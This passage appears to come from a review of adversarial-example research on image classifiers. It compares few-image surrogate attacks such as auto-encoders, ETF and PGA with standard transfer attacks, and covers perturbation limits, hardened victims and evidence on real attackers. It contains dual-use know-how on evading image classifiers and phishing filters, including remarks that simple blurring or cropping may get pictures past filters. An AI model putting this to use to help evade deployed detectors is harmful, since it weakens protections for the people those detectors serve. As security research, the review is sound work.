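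The gap between HIT and ETF doesn't show that training a surrogate is better against hardened victims, because ETF had a limit of 25.5 instead of 16, and the victims and pictures were different.

### Whether it helps to know about the defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how much an attacker gains from knowing that the victim is hardened. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 ordinary and hardened models, but none of the surrogates was trained on only a handful of images. The table gives the victims' mean error rates on ImageNet for one of the better attacks, at ε = 4.

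| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary victims | Hardened victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Without an attack, the hardened victims had error rates of 24.22% and 28.34%. An ordinary surrogate added less than 2 points of error, and a hardened one added 8. Averaged over all nine attacks, the gap was smaller, with an ordinary surrogate adding 1.7 points and a hardened one 3.4 to 4.4. Attacks work best when the surrogate is the same kind of model as the victim, which suggests that the full-data surrogate in Sun and colleagues' test did worse partly because it was a different kind.

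Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. If the defender announces a hardened model, the attacker matches it and gets 36.41%. If the defender doesn't reveal its choice, its best strategy is to use an ordinary model about a fifth of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure which model it faces. This limits the attacker to 36.07%. Knowing about the defence therefore gains the attacker only 0.34 points here, and at most about one point for any of the attacks.

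The value is so small because the attacker in the game already expects a hardened victim and picks a hardened surrogate about 95% of the time. An attacker who would otherwise have used an ordinary surrogate gains much more, 6.4 points in this example. With few-image surrogates, the attacker might not have to choose, since ETF did well on both kinds of victim. But that result comes from one network design and a perturbation limit six times as large.

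### What real attackers do

In most of this research, the attacker trains a network and computes gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that anyone does this outside a laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which differed from anything in its training data. The researchers studied 100 of the evasive pages more closely and found tricks that had been known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) likewise describes phishers who evaded a detector by using blurring, cropping and misspellings.

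The 9,000 pages would not include any that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been uncertain about them. A successful no-box attack would be especially hard to find, because the attacker sends no test queries and the only trace is a slightly noisy picture. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

The more sophisticated recorded cases don't look like no-box attacks either. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews several, including red-team exercises, and finds that the attacker typically begins by finding a way to query the model without limit. In one surrogate attack, the attackers had plenty of information about the victim, a detector made by the security company Proofpoint. They used that information to train a proxy model, then computed adversarial examples on the proxy.

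*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, citing earlier work by Apruzzese, that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests commercial image-moderation services with simple transformations and no optimisation, partly because attacks transfer much less well when the surrogate's data and design do not match the victim's.

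Real systems also have more than one line of defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers, all of which an attacker has to get past. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. A no-box attacker would not be caught for sending many queries, but would also get no feedback about which layer had caught the picture.

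Of the attacks in this literature, HIT is closest to what real attackers are known to do, since it only blurs a picture and draws circles on it. Someone who only wants to get a picture past an automatic filter could ignore the perturbation limit. Cropping or heavy blurring may then be enough, leaving little reason to train a surrogate.

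## How near these attacks come to standard transfer

The two main few-image studies both report attacks that come close to standard transfer. Li and colleagues describe their auto-encoders as "sometimes even on par" with surrogates trained on the victims' own training set, and Sun and colleagues report that ETF is only about 3% behind such a surrogate. The numbers behind both claims are correct, but they come from tests with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and a basic attack on the full-data surrogate. With a lower limit or a better attack, the full-data surrogate outperforms the few-image methods.

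### Twenty images against 1.2 million

In the 2020 study, the victim models classified 87.55% of the clean pictures correctly. The attack from the best auto-encoders reduced this to 31.26%, a relative drop of 64.3%. The attack from the full-data surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, reduced it to 36.26%, a relative drop of 58.6%.

| Surrogate | Victim accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Correct answers removed, ε = 0.1 | Victim accuracy, ε = 0.08 | Correct answers removed, ε = 0.08 |
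|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoders, 20 images each | 31.26% | 64.3% | 43.11% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | 36.26% | 58.6% | 39.24% | 55.2% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the auto-encoders lower victim accuracy by 5 points more than standard transfer does, but at 0.08 they lower it by 4 points less. The main paper reports only the results for 0.1, and those for 0.08 are in the supplement.

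At 0.1, the auto-encoders did better against seven of the eight victims, all except ResNet-152, a larger version of the full-data surrogate. About 70% of their total lead came from two victims, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2, and at 0.08 they led only on those two.

When the perturbation limit fell from 0.1 to 0.08, the auto-encoders lost almost 12 points and the ResNet-50 only 3. The ResNet-50's attack therefore gained very little from the higher limit, which suggests that its algorithm was holding it back. Li and colleagues report using plain I-FGSM for all 300 steps on the ResNet-50, but the intermediate level attack (ILA) for the last 100 of the auto-encoders' 300 steps.

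ILA can greatly strengthen attacks made with an ordinary classifier. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, adding it cut the number of correct answers by 38%. If it did the same for the ResNet-50, victim accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 would fall from 36.26% to about 22%, well below the auto-encoders' 31.26%. That is only a rough guess, since the data and the perturbation limit were different. The 2020 study did not run ILA on the ResNet-50 or I-FGSM alone on the auto-encoders, and either test would make the comparison fairer.

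Other evidence suggests that a full-data surrogate can do much better than 58.6%. In the tests of HIT, the drawn-circle attack, a ResNet-152 with a stronger algorithm fooled a different set of victim models on 89% of pictures at a perturbation limit of 16, well below the 25.5 used here. Success in those tests also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the choice of surrogate, so a comparison with a single ResNet-50 is weak evidence about standard transfer attacks in general.

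### The gap of three per cent

Sun and colleagues compared ETF with a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet. The full-data surrogate classified 63.24% of new images correctly, and the ETF surrogate 2.36%. Yet PGD attacks reduced victim accuracy to 14.25% with the full-data surrogate and 17.37% with the ETF surrogate. The paper's abstract reports this 3.1-point difference as "3%".

They also tried three variants of PGD on both surrogates. Randomly resizing the picture made no real difference to ETF, but it strengthened the full-data attack against all seven victims, lowering their average accuracy to 9.74%. An attacker with the full training set would almost certainly use resizing, since it was already well known. Victim accuracy is 7.6 points higher under ETF than under this stronger attack, which means the victims get almost twice as many pictures right.

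Including Inception-v3 among the victims also makes the few-image attack look closer to standard transfer. Inception-v3 classified 28.15% of the pictures correctly under full-data PGD but only 20.22% under ETF. Without it, the gap between ETF and full-data PGD grows from 3.1 to 5.0 points. ResNets may be poor surrogates for Inception-v3, since it was also the victim on which the 2020 auto-encoders had their biggest lead over a full-data ResNet.

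The gaps were far wider in other settings from the same study. The table shows mean victim accuracy. The ETF column uses PGD steps throughout, and the last column shows the best result among the four algorithms.

| Test | Clean | ETF | Full data, PGD | Full data, best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 0.1 | 66.99% | 17.37% | 14.25% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 66.99% | 42.61% | 23.69% | only PGD reported |
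| ImageNet, limit on total size | 66.99% | 25.58% | 10.78% | 2.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 93.74% | 22.38% | 3.11% | 2.79% |

The abstract reports the smallest gap in the table. When the perturbation limit is halved, attacks using the full-data surrogate still remove 64.6% of the correct answers, while ETF's share drops to 36.4%. On CIFAR-10, seven times as many images are still classified correctly after ETF as after full-data PGD.

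Sun and colleagues also write that ETF with 10,000 images performs as well as a surrogate trained on 1.2 million. ETF's 14.24% matches the 14.25% for full-data PGD but is 4.5 points behind the version with random resizing.

When the researchers repeated the test on 5,000 pictures, they seem to have rerun only the few-image attacks. All 28 full-data results in that comparison (four algorithms on seven victims) match those for the original 1,000 pictures to the last digit. The apparent further narrowing of the gap, to less than a point for one variant of ETF, is therefore probably an artefact.

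Hardened victims are the exception, since the few-image surrogate does better than standard transfer against them. It did so against the hardened ResNet-50s already described and against four hardened CIFAR-10 models with a clean accuracy of 88.75%. ETF lowered that accuracy to 71.20%, while full-data PGD lowered it only to 83.55%.

### One scale for both studies

Sun and colleagues also compare ETF with the 2020 auto-encoders, listing a mean victim accuracy of 17.37% for ETF and 29.29% for the auto-encoders. The auto-encoder figures are those published in 2020, not results of a new test, apart from a difference of 0.02 points for the wide ResNet. The victims in the 2020 study classified about 87% of clean pictures correctly, but the table lists the figures under a clean accuracy of 66.99%. This makes the auto-encoder attack appear to reduce accuracy by less than it did.

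Dividing each result by its own study's clean accuracy makes the comparison fairer. The next table gives these ratios for the seven victim designs that both studies used, all at ε = 0.1. It includes the auto-encoders trained by adversarial restoration, which Malik and colleagues tested on the 2020 pictures.

| Surrogate and attack | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers removed |
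|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETF | 10 | 67.0% | 29.9% | 55.4% |
| Full-data ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 1.2 million | 87.1% | 34.0% | 60.9% |
| Auto-encoders of 2020 | 20 | 87.1% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Auto-encoders, adversarial restoration with labels | 20 | 87.1% | 22.8% | 73.8% |
| ETF | 1,000 | 67.0% | 17.4% | 74.1% |
| Full-data ResNet-18, PGD | 1.2 million | 67.0% | 14.3% | 78.7% |
| Full-data ResNet-18, random resizing | 1.2 million | 67.0% | 9.7% | 85.5% |

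ETF's lead over the 2020 auto-encoders shrinks from 12 points to 8, and ETF needs 50 times as many images for that lead. With ten images, ETF seemed level with the auto-encoders (29.9% against 29.3%), but on this scale it is 11 points behind. The improved auto-encoders need only twenty images to match ETF, although they need a new surrogate for every twenty images.

Gaps of a few points in this table mean little. The rescaling accounts for images that the victim models misclassified without any attack, but not for how hard the other images were to attack. Both studies used images from ImageNet's validation set and the same seven model designs, so their clean accuracies should be nearly equal. Instead, they differ by about 20 points, while chance would move the average over 1,000 images by only a point or two. The researchers must have chosen or prepared their images differently, or used different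 versions of the networks. If the 2020 images were easier to recognise, they were probably also harder to attack. If something had already weakened the victim models in the later study, they were easier for ETF to fool. In either case, the table would understate how well the auto-encoders performed relative to ETF.

About half of ETF's remaining lead comes from SENet, whose clean accuracy was oddly low in the later study. Without SENet, ETF removes 72.5% and the 2020 auto-encoders remove 68.7%.

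The full-data rows are another reason for caution. I-FGSM and PGD are almost the same attack, and both surrogates were ResNets trained on the same photographs, yet one removed 61% of the correct answers and the other 79%. Part of the difference may be that the ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than the ResNet-50. But if most of it comes from how the two studies ran their tests, ETF's 8-point lead is well within the uncertainty.

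In their test on hardened models, Sun and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with all three kinds of surrogate, which allows a direct check of the rescaling. The auto-encoders removed 64.7% of its correct answers, ETF 75.6% and the full-data surrogate 88.2%. The first two figures are close to those in the table, so the rescaling may not be far off, but this is only one victim, from the same family as ETF's surrogate.

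### The earlier methods under one protocol

*PGA* has the broadest comparison under equal conditions, with 4,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation limit of 16 for every method. Four of the methods adjust each image separately, and the other four train a generator. Three of the generator methods, CDA, GAPF and FACL, are older and were designed for an attacker with a fully trained surrogate, but here they used one trained with plain SimSiam.

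| Method | Type | Success on convolutional victims | Success on transformers and perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoders of 2020 | Each picture separately | 37.87% | 16.42% |
| ETF | Each picture separately | 39.59% | 23.17% |
| CDTA | Each picture separately | 35.67% | 22.12% |
| AGS | Each picture separately | 50.26% | 31.39% |
| CDA | Generator | 44.20% | 27.68% |
| GAPF | Generator | 56.41% | 32.79% |
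| FACL | Generator | 54.38% | 33.08% |
| *PGA* | Generator | 71.39% | 47.50% |

The auto-encoders and ETF are less than 2 points apart on the convolutional victim models. ETF has a clearer lead on the newer designs, where the auto-encoders' success rate falls by more than half. The auto-encoders presumably used the rotation or jigsaw task because they had no labels, so their best version is missing from the table.

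Every method does 14 to 24 points worse on the transformers and perceptrons. When Peng and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 images, every older generator method scored below even *PGA*'s 16% on the transformer Swin-B.

None of the eight methods in the table used a surrogate trained on the full ImageNet collection, so the table can't show how far *PGA* is from standard transfer. The HIT tests allow a very rough comparison because they had the same limit and similar convolutional victims. In those tests, the transfer attack succeeded about 66% to 89% of the time, depending on its surrogate, and *PGA*'s 71% is within that range. An attacker with 4,000 images may therefore do about as well as one who downloads a poorly chosen full-data model. However, the two sets of tests used different images and victims, and adding one downloaded ResNet to the *PGA* protocol would give a much better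 comparison.

AGS's designers reported that it matched or beat models pretrained on ImageNet, and *PGA* beats AGS by 21 points on the convolutional victims. These results don't establish that *PGA* also beats standard transfer, because how well a pretrained model does depends on the algorithm used with it, as both the 2020 and the 2022 comparisons show.

### Noise that people can see

Few-image surrogates compare best with standard transfer when the perturbation limit is high and the noise is most visible. At a limit of 0.1, the 2020 auto-encoders beat a ResNet-50, but at 0.08 they lose to it. At 0.05, ETF is 19 points behind its full-data counterpart. The gap on Clarifai's celebrity recogniser also widened when the limit fell from 0.1 to 0.08.

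One reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues wrote that if the changes were noticeable, "the validity of the experiment setup will be hurt." After seeing examples, the reviewer agreed that the pictures at 0.1 had some artefacts, but raised the score to 7 because the attack also worked "to some extent" at 0.03, where the changes should be harder to see. The higher score was generous, because the attack removes about 11% of the correct answers at 0.03. The results that make the method look practical come from the experiments at 0.1, where the artefacts appeared.

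When it accepted the paper, the conference asked Li and colleagues to add example pictures at several perturbation sizes. The published supplement shows examples, but it omits the results at 0.03 and the error bars that a reviewer had wanted. At 0.1, the auto-encoders beat the ResNet-50 by 5 points, not much more than the 3 points by which their own results varied between repeated runs. The lead is probably real for that particular ResNet-50, but so small that a modest improvement in the ResNet-50's attack would eliminate it.

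A reviewer asked for a comparison with universal perturbations, but the published paper has none. The request turned out to be more important than it looked, because a year later a simple checkerboard did better than the auto-encoders.

Sun and colleagues used the same limit of 0.1 for their main results and presented sample pictures to verify that the changes are "truly imperceptible". A few samples can't establish that, and the researchers did not ask any viewers. Given the moiré patterns in the earlier study, the claim seems unlikely to hold for all pictures, though attacks with the same limit can differ a good deal in visibility.

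The researchers also ran two detectors, which try to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. The detectors caught 96.67% and 97.78% of ETF's pictures, compared with 97.22% and 99.99% for PGD on the full-data surrogate. ETF evaded them slightly more often, but a detection rate of about 97% does not really support the researchers' conclusion that ETF has a high probability of evading detection.

### Old victims

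All eight victim designs in the 2020 study date from 2018 or earlier. Sun and colleagues reused seven of them in 2022, and the nine convolutional victims in *PGA* are from the same generation. Reusing victims makes papers easier to compare, but most of the evidence therefore concerns networks that were several years old when the attacks appeared.

The attacks have had much lower success rates against the newer designs, transformers and perceptrons. It isn't clear how much of this comes from better training and how much from the mismatch with the surrogates, which were all convolutional. A standard transfer attack with a convolutional surrogate would face the same mismatch, but a standard attacker can download a transformer instead. Nobody seems to have trained a transformer surrogate on a few thousand images. The gap between the two kinds of attacker may therefore be wider on modern victims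 than on older ones.

### Training data that both sides share

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 earlier transfer attacks and find that in nearly all of them the surrogate and victim models were trained on overlapping data with overlapping labels. If that overlap raises the scores, few-image attacks have been compared against an unrealistically high baseline.

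They collected about 2 million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services. They trained surrogates on up to 25 classes, with about 1,000 pictures per class, and used several surrogates together to train a generator. The victim models were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. They then repeated the attack with surrogates trained on all 1,000 classes of the victims' training set. The table gives the average fall in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points.

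| Surrogates used together | Own pictures, 14 classes | Own pictures, about 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Sharing the victims' data and classes added between 4 and 14 points over surrogates trained on about 25 classes. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this prior knowledge leads researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer. They are probably right, but the surrogates in the last column also had more training pictures. ImageNet has 1.2 million, nearly 50 times as many as the 25-class surrogates had. Some of the gain may come from having more pictures of more things, regardless of whether the victims had trained on them. Training surrogates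 on a million pictures of the same 1,000 classes that the victims had not trained on would separate the two effects.

Even without any shared data, attacks were stronger when the surrogates separated more classes. With the three networks in the first row, two-class surrogates lowered victim accuracy by 33.63 points, compared with 53.89 for surrogates with about 25 classes. Using more networks also helped. A single two-class surrogate lowered accuracy by 20.51 points, about 13 fewer than all three together. Few-image attackers usually train one surrogate at a time on one design, and they might gain from training several.

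The victim's number of classes may also affect the results. When Jalwana and colleagues reversed the roles and attacked their small classifiers from ImageNet models, accuracy fell by an average of 31 points for victims with two classes, 38 points for those with 14 and 50 points for those with 25. They suggest that networks with fewer classes learn different internal features. Another possible reason is that a victim with more classes has more ways to be wrong. Nearly all the few-image results come from victims with 1,000 classes, so they might overstate the danger to a system that makes a yes-or-no decision. The CIFAR-10 test is some evidence against this, because its victims have only ten classes and ETF still removed 76% of their correct answers.

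Few-image attacks also benefit from some knowledge that an outsider would lack. The auxiliary images in the main tests came from ImageNet's validation set, and ETF's usual surrogate has one image for each of the victims' 1,000 classes, which an outsider could not know to collect. ETF doesn't depend on this completely, since it still removed 55% of the correct answers with only ten images. Shared knowledge may still inflate the scores of both few-image attacks and standard transfer, and nobody has measured which gains more. The fairest comparison for a few-image surrogate would be a full-size classifier trained on separate pictures of the same classes. No published test seems to include one, although the 2 million downloaded pictures would be enough to train it.
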